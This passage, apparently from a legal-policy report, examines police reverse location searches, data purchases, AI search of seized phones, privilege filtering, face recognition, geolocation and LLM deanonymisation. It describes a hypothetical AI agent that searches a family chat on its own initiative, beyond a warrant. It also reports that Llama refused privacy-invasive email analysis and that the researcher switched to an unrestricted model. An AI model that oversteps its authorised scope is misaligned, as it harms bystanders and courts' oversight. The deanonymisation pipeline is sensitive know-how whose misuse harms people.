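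Colorado's Supreme Court had taken the opposite view in *People v. Seymour* (2023), a case about search terms. It held that the size of the database did not by itself make a warrant too broad, because the search parameters filtered out nearly everyone.

The Colorado court's focus on the filter is more convincing. If a program checks an account and returns nothing, police learn only that its owner did not match. The intrusion grows when police receive the 19 sets of locations, and again when they track nine people's movements outside the circle. But a narrow filter at the start cannot justify whatever officers choose to do next, and the Chatrie warrant was weak because it left those later choices to them.

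A judge should therefore approve each step separately, after police explain why they selected particular accounts. This is feasible. The Congressional Research Service describes a county detective in Minnesota who obtained another warrant before asking Google for identities. Separate approval would add some delay, but the Virginia officers had already taken 25 days to ask for their first warrant.

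### Tower dumps

A tower dump is usually less precise than a geofence. The mast records in *Carpenter* placed the phone within an area of one-eighth of a square mile to four square miles. A single dump can therefore include thousands of people. In New Jersey's *Bryant* case, warrants covering an hour and 45 minutes collected data on 10,477 users, according to Mondaq's *New Jersey Appellate Court Sets Constitutional Limits on Tower Dump Warrants*. The police had also asked for names, billing addresses, dates of birth and Social Security numbers.

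Tower dumps are most useful for investigating a series of crimes. Suppose somebody robs shops in three towns that are far apart, and 4,000 phones connect to the nearest mast each time. Software compares the three lists and finds two phones on all of them, one belonging to the robber and one to a delivery driver. The method would work badly if the shops were on the same street, because residents' phones would also be on all three lists.

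Court Watch's *Judge Rules Tower Dumps Search Inherently Unconstitutional* (2026) reports that US investigators used a tower dump in 2025 to identify a man accused of robbing several gun shops in Pennsylvania. The theft of guns is a strong reason to use the technique. Another request, in 2026, concerned vandalism at an aviation facility in Vermont.

*Chatrie* did not address tower dumps, but Kagan's opinion applies its rule to cell-tower records "as much as" to Location History. That makes it hard to defend an earlier ruling by a federal court in Michigan that obtaining tower-dump data was not a search because five hours of data was too little. Police will probably need a warrant for most tower dumps.

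Judges still disagree about whether a warrant is enough. On 5 August 2026 Carlton Reeves, a federal judge in Mississippi, ruled that tower dumps are always unconstitutional. FBI agents investigating violent crimes around Jackson had applied for four warrants in February 2025, and a magistrate judge had refused them. Reeves upheld the refusal because the warrants would have given police the records of many people who were just passing by. He relied on *Chatrie*, while the magistrate judge had relied on the Fifth Circuit's decision in *Smith*.

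The New Jersey court had rejected the warrants in *Bryant* but held that a sufficiently specific warrant supported by probable cause could be valid. The Mississippi ruling goes further, but Arnold & Porter's *Signal Lost* (2026) notes that it does not bind other courts, or even other judges in the same district.

A complete ban on tower dumps would remove a useful way of finding serial offenders. Police could instead ask each phone company to compare its own lists and return only the numbers that appear at several scenes. In the three-town example, police would receive two numbers rather than up to 12,000 entries. A judge could still refuse a dump for a single incident in a busy area, because there would be no other list to compare it with.

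### Search terms and chatbot prompts

To answer a keyword warrant, Google's staff write a query and run it against billions of daily search records. The results can include longer searches that contain the same words. The Congressional Research Service explains that a warrant for "123 Main Street" might return someone who wanted to rent a flat there. Google removes the account identifiers but leaves the search, its time and its approximate location. Police then choose which users to identify, sometimes with a second warrant.

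In *Seymour*, police investigating an arson attack that killed five people in a Denver house asked Google who had searched for the address in the two weeks before the fire. Google returned five IP addresses. The warrant affected few people because the search term was rare and the period short. A warrant for searches of an abortion pill's name could affect thousands of people, many of them searching for intimate medical reasons.

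In *Commonwealth v. Kurtz*, a Pennsylvania rape and kidnapping case, police asked Google who had searched for the victim's address in the week before the attack. Google's answer led them to the man prosecutors later charged. The lead opinion in the state's Supreme Court found no reasonable expectation of privacy in ordinary internet searches, reasoning that users choose to type the words and could use a library or make a phone call instead.

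That reasoning looks weaker since *Chatrie*, in which the Supreme Court refused to treat ordinary phone use as a voluntary surrender of privacy. But the holding covers only locations, and Alito listed Google searches among the records whose status is now unclear. The Congressional Research Service also treated the point as unsettled in September 2026. NACDL's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), an advisory from the US association of criminal defence lawyers, identifies new arguments for challenging a range of surveillance technologies. The association helped litigate Chatrie's case, so it has reason to read the ruling broadly.

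Chatbots create a similar kind of record. In 2025 US Homeland Security investigators obtained a warrant requiring OpenAI to identify who had entered particular prompts into ChatGPT. They already knew the wording from an undercover conversation with the suspect, which made a mistaken match unlikely. A warrant for every user who had asked about a certain poison would be much broader and would include novelists and worried parents.

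### Who still has the data?

Google can no longer answer geofence warrants for Location History. In 2023, it announced that it would move the data from its servers to users' phones and cut the default storage period from 18 months to three. It had moved the data by July 2025. Before that, it had objected to more than 3,000 such warrants on constitutional grounds, according to Criminal Legal News' *Beyond Geofence Warrants*. Police who want someone's Location History now generally need that person's phone, so they must first know whose phone to look for.

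This change has probably protected more bystanders than any court ruling, because it removed the central database police could search. But no law required the change, and Google or a competitor could build another such database.

Other companies still keep comparable records. Apple, Lyft, Snapchat and Uber have all received geofence warrants, though a judge in the Chatrie case described Google as the only company known to have responded. Apple reported 36 such warrants in 2022 and 26 in 2023, far fewer than Google received. Phone companies keep mast records, and Google still has search records with approximate locations. Some states have set their own limits on access, including Utah, which generally requires a warrant for geofence data and also restricts keyword warrants.

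### Phone-company data in the EU

EU law is stricter about access to data on people who are not suspects. *Prokuratuur* (2021) concerned a defendant convicted in Estonia of several small thefts, misuse of a bank card and violence against people involved in court proceedings. The evidence included phone-company records that a prosecutor had authorised police to obtain. The Court of Justice ruled on prosecutors' independence, and France's Court of Cassation later followed that ruling. The Court of Justice also said that police fighting crime may normally access only the data of people suspected of involvement in a serious crime. They may access other people's data in special situations, such as a terrorist threat, if objective evidence suggests that the data would help.

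A strict reading of that rule would rarely allow a tower dump after a robbery, because police have no suspect and nearly everyone in the records is uninvolved. The rule also applies to short periods if the data allow precise conclusions about someone's private life. Police can argue that a small dump should be treated differently, because one hour of records from one mast may not reveal that much about a person.

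In a 2022 Irish case, however, the Court of Justice allowed governments to require phone companies to store data from places such as stations and airports to fight serious crime. It accepted that authorities could then use the data to learn who had been there at a particular time, which is very close to a reverse search. This ruling is difficult to reconcile with the earlier one, and judges in the member states have to decide how much weight to give the rule about suspects.

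*Bolzano* (2024) adds a check on how serious the crime is. An Italian prosecutor wanted phone records to find whoever had stolen two mobile phones. The request would have exposed people who used or contacted the stolen phones, but not everyone near the thefts. The Court of Justice held that it did not matter whether the data belonged to the phones' owners or to people who used the phones after the thefts. Italy may allow access for offences with a maximum sentence of at least three years, but a judge must be able to refuse if the offence is clearly not serious. A judge could use that power to stop police from searching a city's phone records for a stolen phone.

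Germany shows why these limits matter. After protests against a neo-Nazi march in Dresden in February 2011, police collected around a million connection records from local phone masts, including those of demonstrators, residents and journalists. A regional court later ruled the collection unlawful. In January 2024 the Federal Court of Justice (BGH) held that police could request mast data only if they suspected an offence on a list of particularly serious crimes. The justice ministry has since proposed a lower threshold.

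These Court of Justice rulings concern communications providers, so they do not automatically apply to a map or exercise app. The EU's e-evidence regulation, which began to apply in August 2026, lets authorities order many online services in other member states to produce data. An order must generally specify a user or another unique identifier, unless its only purpose is to identify the user. This requirement suits requests about a known account much better than demands for data about everyone in a given area.

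### Buying location data

Police may not need to demand data if they can buy it. Many free apps send a phone's location and advertising identifier to advertising companies, and data brokers combine these records and sell them. In 2022 journalists and campaigners described Fog Reveal, a product that some US police forces could rent for as little as $7,500 a year. It let officers run a geofence search without going to a judge or through Google's three steps. They drew a shape on a map, saw which of about 250 million devices had been there, and could then follow a device to its overnight location.

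US agencies have argued that they don't need a warrant to buy data because they aren't forcing anyone to hand it over. Anyone with enough money can buy the same data, and it would be odd to forbid detectives to look at what advertisers may use. Buying data can also help in urgent cases such as a kidnapping.

*Carpenter* and *Chatrie* both involved compelled disclosure, so neither decides whether police conduct a search when they buy location data. Much of Kagan's reasoning would still apply. She asked what police learn when they access the data, and rejected the idea that companies can freely pass private information to the government just because people use their phones normally. Paying the broker does not reduce the intrusion on the person whose movements police examine. Courts ought to require a warrant for purchased location histories too, although a court could treat them differently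 because the broker sold them willingly.

Legislators have made little progress in restricting government purchases of personal data from brokers. The US House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act in April 2024 by 219 votes to 199, but the Senate did not vote on it before that Congress ended. In 2025 Montana became the first state to restrict such purchases by state and local authorities. Federal consumer regulators have barred some brokers from selling data about sensitive places, but their settlement with Gravy Analytics and its subsidiary Venntel, which had supplied government agencies, made exceptions for national security and law enforcement.

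In the EU, a broker needs a legal basis under the GDPR to collect and sell location data. Consent to personalised advertising would seldom cover a sale to the police. The police would also need a basis in national law under Article 8 of the Law Enforcement Directive. As written, these rules are stricter than anything in US federal law, but brokers trade location data in Europe too. In 2024 the German news site Netzpolitik and the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk obtained 3.6 billion location points from phones in Germany as a free sample from a broker.

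Neither *Prokuratuur* nor the directive expressly requires a judge to approve police purchases of location data from a broker. The *Landeck* ruling on phones offers an argument for prior review, because a long location history can reveal as much about someone's life as parts of a phone's contents can. Member states could settle this by applying the same test to bought data as to data demanded from a phone company, so that police could not avoid a judge's refusal by paying a broker.

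## Searching a copied device with AI

A copied phone usually holds far more than officers have time to read. At ten seconds each, the 60,000 messages on the invented phone would take about 167 hours, more than four working weeks. Keyword search shortens the work, but it only finds messages that contain the keyword, so a search for "watch" misses messages in which a seller calls stolen watches "tickers". AI tools can find such messages, and can also search pictures, voice messages and foreign languages.

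### How AI search works

An image classifier learns categories, such as watches, weapons or banknotes, from labelled examples and gives every picture a score for each one. Police or the supplier choose the threshold score above which the program flags a picture. A lower threshold finds more of the relevant pictures but also flags more irrelevant ones. Newer models can describe a picture in words, so officers can search for a scene that has no ready-made category.

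To search voice messages, one program turns the speech into text, translating it if necessary, and another searches the text. Errors in the transcript affect the search results. For example, if the first program transcribes a buyer's name as an ordinary word, a search for that name will miss the message.

Embedding search looks for messages that are similar in meaning to the officer's question. A model converts each message into a list of numbers, often several hundred long, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The program converts the question in the same way and returns the messages whose lists are closest to it. A search for stolen watches can therefore return "Three tickers left, cash only", even though the two have no words in common. However, the program returns the closest messages even when nothing on the phone is relevant.

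A large language model can answer questions in ordinary language. A search program first selects passages that seem relevant, and the model writes an answer from them, ideally with a link to each passage. An officer can use the links to check what the answer includes, but they don't reveal messages that the search program missed, such as one in which the seller sends a genuine receipt.

An agent is a language model that also decides what to search for next. If an officer asks who bought the watches, the agent might find a buyer nicknamed "Uncle", collect everything he wrote, and then search a family group chat for his real name. Each step follows from the last, but no officer decided to open the family chat, and the judge's order may not cover searching it.

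### Cellebrite's claims for Genesis

Cellebrite, whose extraction software many European forces use, sells a product of this kind called Genesis. The company opened early access in March 2026 and made Genesis generally available in June. According to its launch article, more than 800 users in about 300 agencies ran Genesis on active cases during early access, and it could analyse more than 35 evidence formats. The company now claims on its product page that Genesis supports more than 40 file types and 120 languages.

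Officers upload their files to Cellebrite's Genesis, ask questions in plain language and receive answers with links to the evidence. Its Deep Investigator option reads apps' underlying databases, so it can search new apps that forensic software does not yet support. Agencies can also turn their own procedures into agents that work "around the clock". Cellebrite says Genesis uses only the evidence uploaded to a single case, marks deleted messages, and does not train models on customers' data.

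In one example from a sheriff's office in Louisiana, officers loaded data from three devices in a child-exploitation case, and Genesis identified 16 unknown victims within 15 minutes. An investigator estimated that manual review would have taken two weeks. If the account is right, it is a strong argument for AI search, and the people who benefited were third parties whose data was on someone else's device.

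All these figures come from Cellebrite or from customers it chose to quote, and neither page gives an error rate. In another of its examples, Genesis narrowed 10,000 video and audio files to the 20 most worth reviewing, but Cellebrite does not say how many of the other 9,980 were relevant. An independent test would have to plant known evidence in a realistic phone copy, then count both the evidence the tool missed and the irrelevant messages it flagged.

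### Tests of language models on evidence

Published research gives only a rough idea of how accurate such tools are. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Digital Forensic Evidence Discovered by Large Language Model*, Khatiwala, Addai and Xu (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-4 on a copy of a Samsung phone from Cellebrite's 2021 and 2022 forensic competitions, which held 13 GB of data, including 61 apps. They turned the copy's databases into tables, gave each row an identifier so they could trace each result to its source, and sampled every sixth row. GPT-4 had to pick out details such as names, email addresses, times and web searches, clean them up, and rate its confidence in each from 1 to 10.

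GPT-4 produced 42 items from 2,000 rows, and 40 of them were correct. The researchers then linked the items in a knowledge graph, where 68 of the 72 connections were correct. Both results are around 95%, but with only 42 items, the true rate for items could plausibly be anywhere from 84% to 99%. The paper's claim that the model found 100% of the relevant evidence is an assumption, because the researchers set the number of missed items to zero in the formula.

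Two of the five connections between an email address and an app were wrong. In one, GPT-4 linked another person's address to Twitter because the two appeared together in the data, although no log supported the link. Khatiwala and colleagues caught the error by checking the graph against the competition's solutions, which an investigator on a real case does not have.

Cleaning up the data can also introduce errors. In one of the paper's examples, the database contains an address beginning "heisenbergercarro", while the cleaned version begins "heisenbergcarro" and has a confidence score of 10. The difference may be a typing error in the paper, but on a real phone, dropping two letters could turn one person's address into another's.

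GPT-4 was released in 2023. Current models would probably make fewer mistakes, but a police force would still have to test them on material like its own.

*Scout* (Murtuza, 2025) describes a prototype that suggests which files investigators should examine first. It passes text to language models, recordings to a transcription program, and pictures and videos to models that can process them. Murtuza tested it on material including the Enron emails, a public collection of about 600,000 real messages from a collapsed energy company. The paper shows sample results but omits accuracy figures, saying that the models' output varies between runs. That variation is a good reason to publish the results of many runs, since an officer who runs a search only once may miss what a second run would find.

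Murtuza accepts that Scout will overlook some relevant files and says that investigators must still examine everything it does not flag. Doing so would catch what Scout missed, but officers would then read as many private messages as they did without the software.

In the study, Meta's Llama models often refused to analyse the emails, describing the task as an invasion of privacy. Murtuza switched to Hermes 3, a model derived from Llama, which analysed them. People whose data is on a phone cannot rely on a model's built-in refusals to protect their privacy, because police and suppliers can choose a different model.

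### Who wrote the 600 irrelevant messages?

Suppose that 30 of the 60,000 messages on the invented phone matter to the stolen-goods case. A tool that finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest returns 27 relevant messages and about 600 irrelevant ones. An officer can read all 627 in under two hours, but only about one in 23 is relevant. The tool also misses three relevant messages, one of which could clear the owner.

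If half of the irrelevant messages are incoming, other people wrote about 300 of them. Those people are unlikely to be a random selection, because software searching for evidence of stolen goods will tend to flag a cousin who is selling an old bicycle, a friend who jokes about stolen goods, and anyone whose slang or language the model handles badly. To judge a flagged message, the officer will usually also read the ones around it. Reading five messages on either side would raise the total from 627 to as many as 6,900.

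The number of irrelevant messages also depends on how many questions police ask and how much of the phone they search.

| Search | Relevant messages flagged | Irrelevant messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One question, whole phone | 27 | About 600 |
| Ten questions, whole phone | At least 27 | About 5,700 |
| One question, three months only | 27 | About 30 |

In the ten-question row, the tool is assumed to flag a new random 1% of the irrelevant messages for each question. In the three-month row, the period is assumed to contain 3,000 messages, including all 30 relevant ones. If police searched the whole phone, a tool with a tenth of the error rate would still flag about 60 irrelevant messages. In this example, a judge's date limit therefore protects other people better than a tenfold cut in the tool's error rate.

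### Does machine search protect privacy?

Supporters of machine search argue that it keeps most private data from human eyes. Richard Posner, then a US federal appeals judge, made this argument about intelligence gathering in 2005, reasoning that a computer cannot invade privacy by sifting data because it is not sentient. On the invented phone, the tool would leave 99% of the irrelevant messages unflagged. A friend who has written about an illness is better off if software scans the messages without flagging them than if a detective reads them.

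The opposing argument is that the volume of data once protected people, because police did not have time to read it all. Justice Samuel Alito similarly observed in *United States v. Jones* (2012), a case about GPS tracking, that before computers the greatest protections of privacy were practical, since long surveillance was difficult and costly. Police did not read most of the German journalist Hendrik Torner's phone because they lacked the time. With a tool that does weeks of reading in minutes, they could have asked for a report on the politics of every contact.

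European courts hold that privacy can be at stake before a person reads anything. The European Court of Human Rights treats the collection and storage of messages as restrictions of private life, as the legal blog Strasbourg Observers (2024) notes in a commentary on the search of a lawyer's smartphone. In 2018, Germany's Constitutional Court held that an automatic number-plate check interferes with the rights of every driver it covers, even if the system finds no match and deletes the plate at once. By the same reasoning, an AI search interferes with the rights of everyone whose data is on the phone, including people whose messages it never flags.

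AI search also creates new material, such as transcripts of voice messages and written descriptions of family photographs. This material makes the phone easier to search again. Cellebrite promotes Genesis partly as a way to re-examine old cases.

Whether machine search protects people's privacy depends mainly on the questions police ask. If they ask one narrow question and read only the results, they probably intrude less than a detective who scrolls through the phone. If they ask a tool to find anything suspicious, they investigate everyone whose data is on the phone, with almost no effort. Police could keep most of the privacy benefit of narrow searches by writing down their questions beforehand and restricting the tool to the apps and dates in the judge's order. The software should also log every query, including those an AI agent chooses, so that a court can compare the log with the order.

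### When a search finds a different offence

Some of the 745 uninvolved people who appear on the hypothetical phone will have mentioned an offence of their own. If one in 50 has, the phone contains evidence that about 15 of them broke the law, perhaps by buying cannabis or not declaring a cash job. A detective looking for watches would probably never notice most of this evidence, but an AI tool might find nearly all of it with one question.

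Computers can also store users' candid conversations with AI chat programs. Murtuza (2026), in *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, recovered readable prompts from chat programs that run on the user's own computer. Murtuza warns that chat logs can include medical and financial details that users thought were confidential, and that the analysis must stay within the warrant.

In the United States, the plain-view doctrine lets officers seize evidence of another crime if they are lawfully in a position to see it and its incriminating nature is immediately apparent. The doctrine developed in searches of physical places, where a warrant for a stolen television gives officers no reason to open a pill bottle. On a computer, officers can argue that they must open every file to find out what it is, which would put everything on the device in plain view if courts accepted the argument.

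Federal agents made the plain-view argument in *United States v. Comprehensive Drug Testing*. They were investigating steroid use in baseball and had a warrant for the drug-test records of ten players. From the testing company's computers, they took a directory that also contained the results of hundreds of other players, whom the league had promised confidentiality. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected the argument in 2009. It also told judges to make the government give up that argument in digital searches, and to have specialists or an outside party separate the data before investigators saw it. In 2010, the court reissued its decision and moved these instructions to a concurring opinion, so they are not binding.

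Other courts have given police more latitude. In *United States v. Williams* (2010), the Fourth Circuit reasoned that a warrant to search a computer implicitly allows officers at least a brief look at every file, so the plain-view doctrine covers whatever they see. The Michigan ruling in *Hughes*, where police searched a phone for drug evidence and then for evidence of a robbery, is closer to the Ninth Circuit's approach.

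AI search weakens the reasoning in *Williams*, because officers have less need to open every file if software can first sort them by relevance to the warrant. It also makes it harder to describe a find as chance if the tool labels drugs, weapons and nudity by default, because somebody chose to look for them. Police could avoid this problem by switching off categories unrelated to the case.

German law is more permissive. Under section 108 of the Code of Criminal Procedure, officers must provisionally seize any objects they come across that point to another offence, even a minor one. Courts object if police deliberately use a search to look for such finds, and may exclude the evidence. That limit is hard to enforce when police search a phone unless someone records what they searched for.

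German investigators also have wide discretion over how they search. In January, the Bundesgerichtshof (2026), Germany's Federal Court of Justice, ruled on two laptops that police had taken seven months earlier from a terrorism suspect's home. The suspect objected that they belonged to his wife and daughter. The court allowed police to search both because he shared control of them, and it left investigators to decide, in the first instance, how to review the laptops, how much to review and how long to take. Under this approach, investigators would also choose any AI software and the questions they put to it, though the decision did not concern AI.

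Dutch police may generally use evidence of another offence that they find during a lawful search, provided the search was not a pretext. The Code of Criminal Procedure lets a prosecutor release data from phone taps and some other covert measures for a different investigation. Ouwerkerk and Crijns propose requiring a new judicial review before police use phone data against a different suspect, which would be especially useful for AI search. If police obtained messages while investigating stolen watches and found that a friend had bought cannabis, they would have to explain why that purchase justifies using the messages.

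### Messages with lawyers, doctors and journalists

The law specially protects some conversations, above all those between lawyers and their clients. Police have to find these messages before they can leave them unread, which is difficult in a large collection.

In *Saber v. Norway* (2020), a case before the European Court of Human Rights, Norwegian police suspected two people of conspiring to murder Mohammed Imran Saber and copied his phone to look for conflicts between him and the suspects. Saber said the phone contained messages with lawyers who were defending him in another case. A city court began to organise the filtering of these messages, but returned the copy to the police because the Norwegian Supreme Court had ruled, in an unrelated case, that police should filter such data themselves. A police officer then filtered the copy.

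The European Court found that Norway had violated Saber's right to respect for his correspondence because it had no clear procedure for protecting privileged messages. There was no evidence that investigators had read any such messages, and the court left open whether an independent body must filter them out. Norway has since introduced procedural guarantees through Supreme Court rulings and a directive from its Prosecutor General, according to the Council of Europe's *Norway enhances legal framework concerning police search and seizure of data*. In *Särgava v. Estonia* (2021), the court found inadequate safeguards in the examination of a lawyer's laptop and phone.

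The Netherlands developed a more detailed procedure after prosecutors' own filtering failed in one case. In 2015, tax investigators obtained about two million files from a company that hosted an asset manager's email. They searched the files by keyword and read emails between the asset manager's staff and their lawyers. They later selected about 3,000 files that might be privileged. A designated officer reduced these to 150 by looking at the beginning and end of each, and a prosecutor read those and held back 50. The investigators received the other 100.

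The Dutch Supreme Court set new rules in a ruling of 12 March 2024, reproduced in NLFiscaal's *Hoge Raad beantwoordt prejudiciële vragen over verschoningsrecht advocaten* (2024) ("Supreme Court answers preliminary questions on lawyers' privilege"). Once there is a reasonable suspicion that data include privileged material, a prosecutor may organise the filtering only if it can be done without reading that material, for example with an automated search for lawyers' names. The prosecutor may not even see metadata that reveals a lawyer-client relationship. If someone has to read the files, the investigating judge must take charge. Police officers may help the judge only if they have no role in the case.

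Judges turned the ruling into a working procedure in de Rechtspraak's *Werkwijze filtering digitaal verschoningsgerechtigd materiaal* (2025) ("procedure for filtering digital privileged material"), a document from the Dutch judiciary. It usually works as follows:

1. A technician copies the data and stores it where the investigators cannot reach it.
2. The defence gives the judge the names, phone numbers and email addresses of lawyers, doctors and others with a duty of confidentiality. The prosecutor may not see the list.
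3. The judge checks the names and approves the search terms. General words such as "lawyer" and "confidential" are normally left out because they produce too many false hits.
4. An officer from outside the case runs the search, hides every match and gives the remaining data to the investigators.
5. If there is reason to doubt the result, the judge can check it or let the defence lawyer look for privileged messages that the search missed.

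The judge can also begin with the most relevant period or type of data and keep the rest from the investigators, which protects everyone whose data is on the phone. The privilege is narrower, because it covers what the phone's owner wrote to a doctor but probably not what a friend told the owner about a diagnosis.

The government may now weaken this procedure. In July, de Rechtspraak (2026) released minutes of a meeting about a justice ministry proposal. The proposal would let investigators read everything in a bulk collection except specific items that they reasonably suspect are privileged. Judges, prosecutors and police at the meeting supported it. Some said that disputes over filtering delay investigations for years, and one participant knew of a case that had been stalled for seven years. The Dutch bar association objected that the proposal discards the Supreme Court's principles and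 could encourage police to seize as much as possible. It also doubted that many cases get stuck.

The delays appear to be concentrated in large fraud cases, where suspects may have consulted teams of lawyers. Speeding up procedures for those cases would be a narrower solution than changing the default for every phone. The proposal depends on investigators having a specific reason to suspect that a message is privileged, but they may not recognise the name of a suspect's divorce lawyer.

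A language model might improve the filtering by spotting legal advice from someone whose name is not on the list. If officers receive only a yes or no for each file, this could arguably count as filtering without reading. Giving them a summary would not, because it would tell them what the lawyer wrote.

AI also makes it more important for police to filter out privileged material before searching a phone, because a language model could use a privileged email in an answer without anyone opening the email. Deleting the email afterwards may not be enough. Dutch prosecutors have acknowledged that searching data can create copies in which erased text becomes readable again, according to the legal news site Advocatie. Police would also need to delete any transcripts, translations and embeddings of the email.

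Journalists' confidential sources are harder to protect with a list of names than lawyers and doctors, who appear in professional registers. To have a source's name filtered out, a journalist must disclose it to someone. The Dutch procedure covers journalists and keeps the list from the prosecutor, but the officer who runs the search still comes from an investigative service.

Since August 2025, the European Media Freedom Act has generally prohibited searches of journalists aimed at identifying their sources. Exceptions need a basis in law, an overriding public interest and, unless the case is urgent, advance approval from a court or another independent authority. These rules help when police know they are dealing with a journalist. But police who copy a civil servant's phone in a fraud case may have no reason to expect a reporter's messages on it, and an AI agent looking for unusual contacts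 could find them before any officer does.

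## Identifying people and inferring what the data does not say

A search of the invented phone might turn up a photograph of a stranger handing over a box, and a chat with a buyer known only as "Uncle". To identify the stranger, investigators can run the face through a database, after sharpening the picture if it is blurred. They can also estimate where the phone's owner took the photograph, and use a language model to look for accounts where "Uncle" posts under his real name. These methods infer information that the records do not contain, so the results are estimates, and a wrong one often points to somebody who has nothing to do with the case.

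### Ten wrong faces in ten million

A face-recognition program converts a face into a list of numbers called a template. To identify a stranger, it compares the stranger's template with every template in a database, gives each pair a similarity score and returns the people who score above a threshold. Some systems instead return a fixed number of the highest-scoring faces, even if none of the scores is very high.

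Suppose the database holds 10 million faces, and the program wrongly matches two different people once in every million comparisons. A single search compares the stranger's face with all 10 million, so it returns about 10 wrong candidates. If the stranger is not in the database, all the candidates are wrong. If the stranger is in it and the program finds them, officers get about 11 candidates, of whom one is right.

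| Faces in the database | Wrong candidates at one false match per million | Wrong candidates at one per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 10 million | 10 | 0.1 |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 10 |

If police searched the 10-million database for all 200 strangers on the hypothetical phone, they would get about 2,000 wrong candidates at the higher error rate.

A stricter threshold returns fewer wrong candidates but also misses more right ones, especially in poor pictures. In tests by the US standards body NIST using good police photographs, the best programs fail to find the right person among millions in well under 1% of searches. Matching a dark still from a shop camera is much harder.

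Errors also affect some groups more than others. In 2025 the UK's National Physical Laboratory published a test of the software British police use to search custody photographs. At a low threshold, searches for white people who were not in the database returned somebody else 0.04% of the time. The rate was 4% for Asian people, 5.5% for Black people and 9.9% for Black women. Police chiefs had raised the threshold in 2024 because of such bias, but soon reversed the decision after forces complained of losing leads. The share of searches that produced a possible match had dropped from 56% to 14%. The complaint was reasonable, since some of the lost leads would have been correct, but the lower threshold put more of the risk of a false match on Black and Asian people in the database.

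### Sharpening a blurred face

Some ways of improving a picture use only what the camera recorded, such as adjusting the contrast or combining several video frames of the same face. AI enhancement adds detail that the camera never recorded. Developers train a model on pairs of sharp and blurred pictures until it can turn a blurred picture into a sharp one that could plausibly have been the original.

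Many different faces look the same when blurred. A model that enlarges a face from 16 by 16 pixels to 128 by 128 turns 256 pixels into 16,384, so more than 98% of the pixels in the result are new. The model fills them with whatever was common in similar training pictures. In 2020, users of PULSE, a research model from Duke University, gave it a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama and got back the face of a white man.

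A restored picture can look more convincing without being more accurate. Yochai Blau and Tomer Michaeli proved in 2018 that, beyond a certain point, making restored pictures look more natural must make them differ more from the originals on average. Enhancement therefore has no single accuracy figure. The error depends on how much detail the blur removed, and a test has to check whether the restored face still belongs to the same person, not just whether it looks real.

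In January 2026, after a masked immigration agent shot and killed a woman in Minneapolis, internet users asked AI tools to remove the mask from pictures of the agent. The tools invented a face, and people online then accused men who had no connection with the shooting. If police ran such a picture through a face search, they would find people who resemble the invented face. It is safer to search with the original picture and keep any enhanced version out of witness line-ups. Courts have also begun to consider whether juries may see enhanced video.

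### Working out where someone took a photograph

Phones often save location coordinates in photographs, but many apps remove them when people share a picture. Vision-language models, which process pictures and text together, can still use clues such as buildings, plants and road signs to estimate where the picture was taken.

How accurately vision-language models can tell where a picture was taken depends heavily on the kind of picture. Grainge, Waheed and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models*, tested 25 models, which did poorly on generic street views but reached 61% accuracy on pictures resembling social-media posts. *Where on Earth?* (2025) tested 13 models that could also search the web, and the best averaged 56%.

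In November, *Where or Who?* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reported results for newer models. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash placed 24% of 4,536 photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr within a kilometre of their true location, and identified the right country for 66% of 5,000 street views. The figures for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol were 17% and 58%. If Gemini did as well on the invented phone as on Flickr, it would place about 4,900 of the 20,000 photographs within a kilometre. Officers would need other evidence to tell these from the other 15,100.

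Specialised location tools had seemed more accurate, partly because of a flaw in the tests. One of them, GeoRanker, compares a picture with a database of pictures whose locations are known, and placed 33% of the Flickr photographs within a kilometre. But more than two-thirds of the test pictures came from photographers who also had pictures in the database. When Jiang and colleagues removed everything by those photographers from the database, GeoRanker's score fell to 12%, compared with 25% when they removed the same number of pictures mostly at random.

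Some of these tools had therefore been recognising the photographer, through cues such as the camera and shooting habits, rather than the place. If a phone's owner has posted hundreds of pictures of their home town, such a tool might decide that a picture they took on a trip elsewhere was also taken in the home town. That mistake could make it look as if the owner was near a crime when they were somewhere else.

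*X Marks the Spot* (2026), which presents another location model, warns that errors may be larger in regions with little training data. Police should therefore be more cautious about the estimated location of a picture that a suspect's relatives sent from a country few people photograph. A correct estimate can also harm people who are not suspects, for example by revealing where a suspect's friend lives from the view through a window.

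### Linking anonymous accounts to names

People often use a made-up name online but mention their job, their city and a hobby over the years. A patient detective could combine these clues to identify someone. Language models make it practical to do this for thousands of accounts.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI agent could identify 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave the agent a summary of each user's posts and let it search the web. The agent correctly identified 226 people, or 67%, and named the wrong person for 25 others, so one in ten of its answers was wrong. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

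In a larger test, the researchers started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people's accounts among about 89,000 Hacker News users. Their method has four steps:

1. A language model summarises what each account reveals about its owner.
2. An embedding search, like the one police can run on messages, finds the 100 most similar accounts.
3. One model picks the likeliest account, and a stronger model checks the choice.
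4. The program gives an answer only if the stronger model's confidence is above a threshold.

With the threshold set so that 99% of its answers were right, the program found 45% of the accounts, compared with 0.1% for an older statistical method. A separate run that varied the number of candidates gave 33% at the same setting, so the exact rate is uncertain, but both figures are far higher than the older method's.

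In these tests, the right account was always among the candidates. Police often cannot know whether it is, and this makes a large difference. Let π be the share of searches in which the right person is among the candidates. In those searches, the program names the right person with probability R and a wrong person with probability W. When the right person is missing, it still names someone with probability F. The share of its answers that are right is then:

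πR / (πR + πW + (1 − π)F)

Suppose R is 45%, and W and F are each 0.5%. If the right person is always among the candidates, 99% of the answers are right. For the same program, the share falls to 47% if the right person is there in only one search in 100.

A stricter threshold can make up for this, but the program then gives fewer answers. In a test on Reddit accounts, Lermen and colleagues estimated that if only one account in 10,000 had a match, the program could still find about 9% of those matches while keeping 90% of its answers right. But a police force would need to know roughly how rare matches are before it could choose the right threshold.

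The real success rate may also be lower, because people who link their accounts publicly are probably easier to identify than people who are hiding. The researchers then tried the method on partly redacted interviews with scientists. The agent identified nine of the 33 scientists, according to the researchers' own checks, and appeared to name the wrong person in two other cases.

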